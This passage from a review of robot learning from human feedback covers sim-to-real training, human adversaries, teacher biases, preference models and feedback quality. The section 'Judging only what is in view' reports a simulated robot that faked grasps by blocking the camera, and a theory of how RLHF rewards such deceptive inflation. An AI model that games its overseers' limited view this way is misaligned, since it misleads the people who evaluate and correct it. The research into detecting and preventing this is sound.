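*Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this explanation. Vision-language-action (VLA) models, such as OpenVLA and π0.5, turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. For each of four tasks, people steered a robot arm through 20 to 50 demonstrations. A program generated 1,000 simulated demonstrations from these, and the researchers trained the models in three ways.

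The first was to imitate the real demonstrations, and the second was to imitate both kinds. The third, RL-Co, began like the second and then added reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward written by the researchers. During that stage, training minimised

loss = reinforcement learning loss + β · error in imitating real demonstrations

where β sets how closely the policy must keep to what people did on the real robot. These are the average success rates on the physical arm:

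| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating real demonstrations | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Imitating real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| RL-Co | 64.0% | 66.1% |

Shi and colleagues then tested π0.5 under changed conditions on one task, picking up an object and placing it in a bowl. They either introduced unfamiliar objects or moved the arm's starting position by 5 cm and rotated it by 30 degrees. The policy that had imitated only real demonstrations did much worse under both changes. Simulated demonstrations made the drop smaller, and RL-Co's success rate fell the least and remained the highest. RL-Co had also done best under ordinary conditions (81%, against 72% and 69% for the other two), but that does not explain the whole difference, because its success rate also fell less.

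All three policies used the same human demonstrations, and nobody gave feedback during the reinforcement learning, so the extra robustness came from practice in simulation. A drawer-opening experiment suggests that the practice itself mattered, not just the extra data. π0.5 succeeded 20% of the time after imitating recordings of a policy already trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 65% for RL-Co, which had roughly the same amount of simulated experience. But this experiment covered only ordinary conditions, and each method's results came from a single trained policy.

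Human demonstrations were still important. Without real demonstrations in either stage, the π0.5 policy succeeded in only 6.3% of attempts at the pick-and-place task on the physical arm. Moving from simulation to a real robot is a severe distribution shift, and the demonstrations helped the policy adapt to it because people had recorded them under the new conditions. But people recorded them in advance, not in response to the policy's behavior.

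Reinforcement learning does not guarantee robustness either. The standard algorithms in RobustRLlib performed much worse under changed conditions, and Tien and colleagues' agents learned to spin and spill during training. Training exposes a policy to more situations, but if the reward is learned, it also brings out the reward's errors.

### People as adversaries

Having people make a robot fail is a more direct way to train it for robustness than having them try to help it succeed, as most human trainers do.

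Early work on this idea used machines as the adversaries. In *Supervision via Competition*, Pinto, Davidson and Gupta (2016) trained a robot to grasp objects while another robot tried to make it fail. The trained robot then grasped 82% of unfamiliar objects, compared with 68% for one trained without an adversary. In *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020), a simulated arm trained against a second arm that got in its way. The trained arm succeeded in about 50% of attempts against that opponent, compared with around 30% for an arm that had trained normally.

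*Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used a person instead of a machine as the adversary. Each of 25 participants spent about ten minutes with a simulated robot that was learning to grasp one of five objects. Whenever the robot picked up the object, the participant chose one of six directions and tried to pull it away. The robot received a reward of 0 if it failed to grasp the object, 1 if it held on, and 1 − α if the participant pulled the object away, where α is the penalty for losing it.

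Duan and colleagues compared these robots with others that trained alone or against a simulated adversary that learned where to pull. Afterwards, they had each robot attempt 50 grasps and applied a pull in a random direction after each one. Averaging their figures over the five objects gives:

| Training | Object grasped | Still held after the pull | Share of grasps that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
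| Against a person | 67% | 47% | 70% |
| Against a simulated adversary | 59% | 47% | 79% |
| Alone | 47% | 26% | 56% |

Robots that trained against people did significantly better than robots that trained alone, both before and after the pull. Much of their advantage came from grasping more objects in the first place, since the pull lowered their success rate by 20 percentage points, about the same as the 21 points for robots that trained alone. But their grasps also held better, with 70% surviving the pull compared with 56% for robots that trained alone. This share is more relevant than the drop in percentage points because a pull can only dislodge an object that the robot has already picked up. The result is some of the most direct evidence that human input during training can make a policy more robust.

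Duan and colleagues found no significant difference between human and simulated adversaries, and the simulated one did better on the share of grasps that survived, so the study is not evidence that the input has to be human. They had expected human adversaries to do better because people can see where a grasp is weak. This seemed to help with a stick, which often came loose only when someone pulled along its length. After the pull, robots trained with human adversaries still held the stick in 67% of attempts, compared with 54% for those trained with the simulated adversary. A pull in almost any direction could dislodge the bottle, so knowing where to pull helped little. Some participants also played badly, and one began avoiding the pulls that the robot had trouble withstanding, apparently to help it.

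A more skilled adversary may do better. In a harder version with all five objects in random positions, one of the researchers acted as the adversary for 200 attempts. After this training, the robot grasped 52% of objects and still held 34% after a pull, compared with 28% and 22% for a robot trained against the simulated adversary. That result comes from a single person who knew how the system worked. Even with this expert, a smaller share of the robot's grasps survived the pull (65% against 79%), so the expert mainly taught the robot to pick up more objects.

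## Studies of people as teachers

One person in the grasping study went easy on the robot, apparently to help it, which a simulated adversary would not have done. Most learning algorithms don't account for this behavior. They treat teachers' errors as random and occurring mostly when two options are nearly equal, as the Bradley–Terry formula does. The Boltzmann model is the formula's counterpart for single actions, in which a person usually picks the better action but sometimes a worse one.

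In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022), Lindner and El-Assady argued that this picture is too simple. A novice can't judge everything an expert can, a doctor probably checks an AI system more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and both teacher and agent change as they work together. They considered B-Pref's flawed teachers a step in the right direction, but objected that the flaws weren't based on human data or research on cognitive biases. The paper is a position paper with no experiment, so evidence on how biases distort a learned reward has to come from other work.

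### A short-sighted teacher

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases and tried to infer from their behaviour what they wanted. In one grid world, a small reward is close by and a larger one is farther away. A person who plans at most four steps ahead overlooks the far reward and walks to the near one. An algorithm that uses the Boltzmann model doesn't allow for short-sightedness, so it infers that the far reward can't be worth much more than the near one.

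Suppose the far reward is really worth 4 and the near one 1, leaving the walking aside. In the simplest version of the model, a person picks the near one with probability 1 / (1 + e³), or about 5%. Ten such choices in a row would have a probability below one in ten trillion, so the algorithm infers that the near reward is worth more. Further demonstrations strengthen this wrong inference. In the simulations, this kind of error was sometimes worse than ignoring the person and keeping the initial guess.

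The best response to a teacher's bias is to model it. Chan and colleagues found that an algorithm often did much better when it knew the type of bias, even if it had the strength wrong. A known bias can even be useful. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of driver preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and this behaviour provided about half the information needed to identify their preferences.

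Nobody will ever have a perfect model of a person, so it matters how much a small error costs. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny bias can cause an arbitrarily large error in the learned reward, if someone designs the bias to do so. They also proved a more hopeful result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

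Here c measures how sharply the fit to a person's choices worsens as the assumed reward moves away from the best-fitting one. The result assumes, roughly, that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this assumption. But in experiments with simulated biases and real human demonstrations, small errors in the model of the person did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. The bound does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so only a better model of the person can tighten it.

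An easier remedy is to keep the Boltzmann model and estimate how noisy each person's choices are. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), this helped with short-sighted people but not with optimists, who overestimate the chance of a good outcome.

### What people compare when they compare clips

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested the standard formula on real people. They taught online workers to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost a small amount for most moves. The workers then compared short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

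The standard formula adds up the rewards within each clip. Suppose each move costs 1, there are no other rewards, and the goal is five moves away. In one clip the van makes two moves towards the goal, and in the other it makes two moves away from it. Both clips total −2, so the formula predicts a coin toss, although most people would surely prefer the first. Knox and colleagues instead applied the idea of regret to single clips:

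regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward an agent could still collect from that point. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second has −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Using these figures in the Bradley–Terry formula, with lower regret counting as better, gives a 98% chance that a person prefers the first clip. This model predicted the workers' choices better than the sum of rewards did, and agents trained with it tended to perform better.

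The finding supports using human feedback to help agents explore, because people who judge a clip partly by where it ends give credit for progress towards rewards the agent has never reached. This may be why the contractors who judged Enduro rewarded the agent for closing in on other cars before it had overtaken any.

But an algorithm that treats such answers as comparisons of summed rewards can learn a badly wrong reward function. Adding 2 to the reward for every move changes no comparison between clips of equal length, yet it turns a penalty of 1 per move into a reward of 1. An agent trained on that reward would avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the episode. Knox and colleagues proved that, under the standard formula, even unlimited comparisons cannot rule out this error in tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails.

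Another option is to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained people to compare clips the way the algorithm assumes they do, and in a separate experiment changed only the wording of the question. Both methods brought answers closer to that assumption, but the effect of wording was statistically significant only in some cases.

### Praise that depends on the agent's skill

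A teacher's standards can also change during training. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green cells. The workers rated every step on a slider from −50 for punishment to 50 for praise. A script controlled the dog, so it didn't learn from the ratings. In its first two attempts, the dog walked through the green cells, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the worker's group. On the third attempt, it took the safe detour in every group.

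These are the average ratings for the first step of that third attempt:

| Earlier behaviour | Rating |
|---|---|
| Walked through green cells | +9.8 |
| Took the safe detour | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

People who had seen worse gave mild praise for the same step that everyone else scolded. The last two groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment shows that standards shift, but it does not show that they rise steadily with skill. Earlier researchers noticed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, possibly because they tire. Fatigue is unlikely to explain this experiment's result, since everyone rated only three short attempts.

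An algorithm that treats these ratings as a fixed reward might average +9.8 and −18.3 into about −4, which describes neither stage of training. More ratings would not help, because the average would still depend on when people gave them. Ji and Chen's Pref-GUIDE avoids some of this drift in ratings by comparing only scores given within a few seconds of each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed treating feedback as a measure of improvement over the agent's current behaviour. Reinforcement learning already has a name for this quantity, the advantage:

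A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is what it can expect if it follows that policy from s onward, and the advantage of a is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose three routes are worth 2, 6 and 10. If the agent always takes the worst route, V is 2, so the middle route has an advantage of +4 and the best route +8. Once the agent always takes the best route, V is 10, and those advantages fall to −4 and zero. A teacher who stops praising good behaviour once the learner does it consistently is therefore giving feedback that matches the advantage.

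The COACH algorithm makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback. If the feedback matches the advantage on average, the policy provably converges to a local optimum. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) gives a similar proof for a variant. However, a real trainer can only estimate the advantage by watching the agent.

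With COACH, a small wheeled robot learned five behaviours from camera images, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, the forerunner of Deep TAMER, it learned only three of them. In one test of TAMER, the trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. The robot then drove forward, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier burst and so lowered the predicted score for staying still below that for driving. With COACH, any praise strengthens the behaviour. However, one of the researchers was the only trainer in these tests, and the results are qualitative.

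Human feedback also lags behind the action it refers to. MacGlashan and colleagues assumed a delay of 0.2 seconds, but a delay of just over a second worked in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), so the right value depends on the task and the trainer.

COACH makes better use of praise, but a teacher still can't praise an action that the agent never tries.

### Judging only what is in view

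Even a teacher with perfect judgement can reward the wrong behaviour if the camera doesn't show everything that matters. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

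Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of such cases. They assumed that a person sees only part of what happens, forms a belief about the rest and prefers the clip with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF then trains the agent to maximise

apparent value = the value a viewer would expect, given what is visible

Suppose a real grasp is worth 10, a fake one is worth 0, and the two look identical. A viewer who is 90% sure that a grasp is real rates it 9. If the robot tries to grasp the object, it succeeds 80% of the time and visibly fails otherwise, so its average rating is 7.2. If it fakes the grasp every time, its average rating is 9. Training therefore favours faking, although faking is worth 0 and trying is worth 8 on average.

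Lang and colleagues proved that if a policy looks best but is not, and the truly best policy does not look best, the first policy must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification*, or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better than the truly best one partly because it makes people overestimate it more. In overjustification, the policy loses some real value by keeping people from underestimating it, as when a robot wastes time holding every object up to the camera. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the viewer.

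Extra comparisons from the same camera don't solve this. Even if the algorithm knows that the viewer is 90% sure the grasp is real, it can learn only the average value of the picture from the answers, which is 0.9 × (real grasp) + 0.1 × (fake grasp). This average is 9 if a real grasp is worth 10 and a fake one 0, but it is also 9 if a real grasp is worth 5 and a fake one 45, in which case the robot should fake the grasp. Lang and colleagues proved that this kind of ambiguity can remain after unlimited comparisons.

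Modelling what the viewer can't see helps in some cases. In four small tests with a simulated person, in which an agent installed software and could hide or display messages, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version given the person's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck because the ambiguity remained. Showing people more is a simpler remedy where it is possible, as it was with the white lines.

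### Asking for feedback or waiting for it

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) screened 199 records on robots that learn from people and work alongside them. Only 20 publications met its criteria, which included testing with real participants and measuring effects on both the robot and the people. Many of these studies had fewer than 25 participants. Several measured mental workload, but only one measured trust and one measured how safe people felt.

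Coroiu and colleagues then ran their own experiment in virtual reality. Participants sorted objects at a workstation while a humanoid robot carried crates to and from them, crossing the paths of two other robots. They also rated, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. One group could give feedback at any time, and the other had to give it after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes.

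| | Volunteered | Requested |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 21 |
| Average answers per person | 5.24 | 9.22 |
| Share of positive answers | 78% | 93% |

Asking produced 76% more answers, with no clear difference between the groups in mental workload or time spent per answer. But volunteered answers matched how safe people later said they had felt, in a questionnaire, much better than requested answers did. There was also weak evidence that volunteered answers reflected how close the robot had come to hitting the participant. People who volunteer answers can report unease as soon as they feel it, whereas a scheduled question may come when nothing is wrong.

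The schedule may have exaggerated this difference. The question appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which could have encouraged approval, and the robot always stopped before a collision, so its distance could always be considered enough. Participants worked at the institute that ran the study. The researchers also excluded four people who gave no feedback, which may make volunteered feedback look better than it was, since its main risk is that people say nothing. Most importantly, the robot followed a fixed navigation program and nobody trained an agent on the answers, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of feedback would produce a better robot.

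Fifteen minutes is also too short to learn much about fatigue. Even short sessions can take a lot of effort, especially when people have to show a robot what to do. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), participants failed at least five times on average for every ten successful demonstrations, and many blamed the joystick. Guidance on what to teach saved time without raising the perceived workload.

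Brain signals might reduce the effort further. Kim and colleagues found that agents learned best when the brain signal had a weight of 0.7 and improved only slowly at 0.1. They suggested starting with a low weight to encourage exploration and raising it later. But their experiments replayed recorded signals, so they can't show whether a person would find giving feedback this way less tiring than pressing buttons.

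### Noticing when an update makes things worse

Kaufmann and colleagues argue that people can keep refining an agent as it learns, but this depends on people noticing when a change has done harm. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested this in *Assessing Policy Updates* with 280 online participants. Participants watched an agent move around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava, and corrected its moves. The system then picked the ready-made policy that agreed best with their corrections. Participants saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. They did this five times, and were told each time that an update could make the agent worse.

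One group saw both policies on the board where they had given the corrections, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and automatically received every update. In that group, 74% of updates improved performance on the board used for feedback, but only 65% improved average performance over 18 boards.

When an update lowered this average, people who had seen the original board chose the better policy 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. People who had seen the board with the biggest difference did so 72.7% of the time. The original board was better for judging local progress. When an update had helped on that board, people who saw that board recognised the improvement 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the board with the biggest difference.

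This matters for policy robustness because a person who watches an agent only in its training conditions may approve a change that makes it worse elsewhere. Satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants who saw the original board were about as satisfied with the demonstrations as those who saw the most different board, and they rated the demonstrations higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

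Choosing the most revealing board required the true score, which is usually unavailable when the reward comes from people's judgements. A practical system might instead look for situations where the two policies act most differently. The policies also came from a set of six trained in advance, so the study tested how well people judge updates rather than how well the agent learns from those judgements.

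### Measuring the quality of feedback

Metz and colleagues proposed seven qualities of good feedback and ways to measure them. The table shows how researchers could measure each one, along with the likely effect of collecting more labels of the same kind:

| Quality | Possible measures | Effect of more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness: people can say what they mean | Which form of feedback they choose when offered several | None |
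| Ease: answering takes little time and effort | Workload questionnaires, response times | More total effort |
| Definiteness: the system knows how certain an answer is | Stated confidence, hesitation | None |
| Context independence: answers don't depend on the situation | Changes in answers as the agent improves | None |
| Precision: the same question gets the same answer | Repeated questions | Random errors average out |
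| Unbiasedness: there is no consistent error | Comparison with known correct answers | None |
| Informativeness: answers improve the reward model | Fall in ensemble disagreement | Helps if the clips show something new |

Whether more labels are worth buying depends on whether people's errors are random or biased. A majority vote reduces random errors when each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. But if people share a misconception, or the camera hides the same thing from all of them, each may be wrong 60% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen answers is then wrong 79% of the time, so the extra labels make the result worse.

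Repeating questions can reveal random errors, but detecting bias requires some correct answers to compare with. Metz and colleagues acknowledged that this is difficult when human feedback is the only source of reward. Without such answers, a researcher who sees nine out of fifteen people agree can't tell whether the nine are right.
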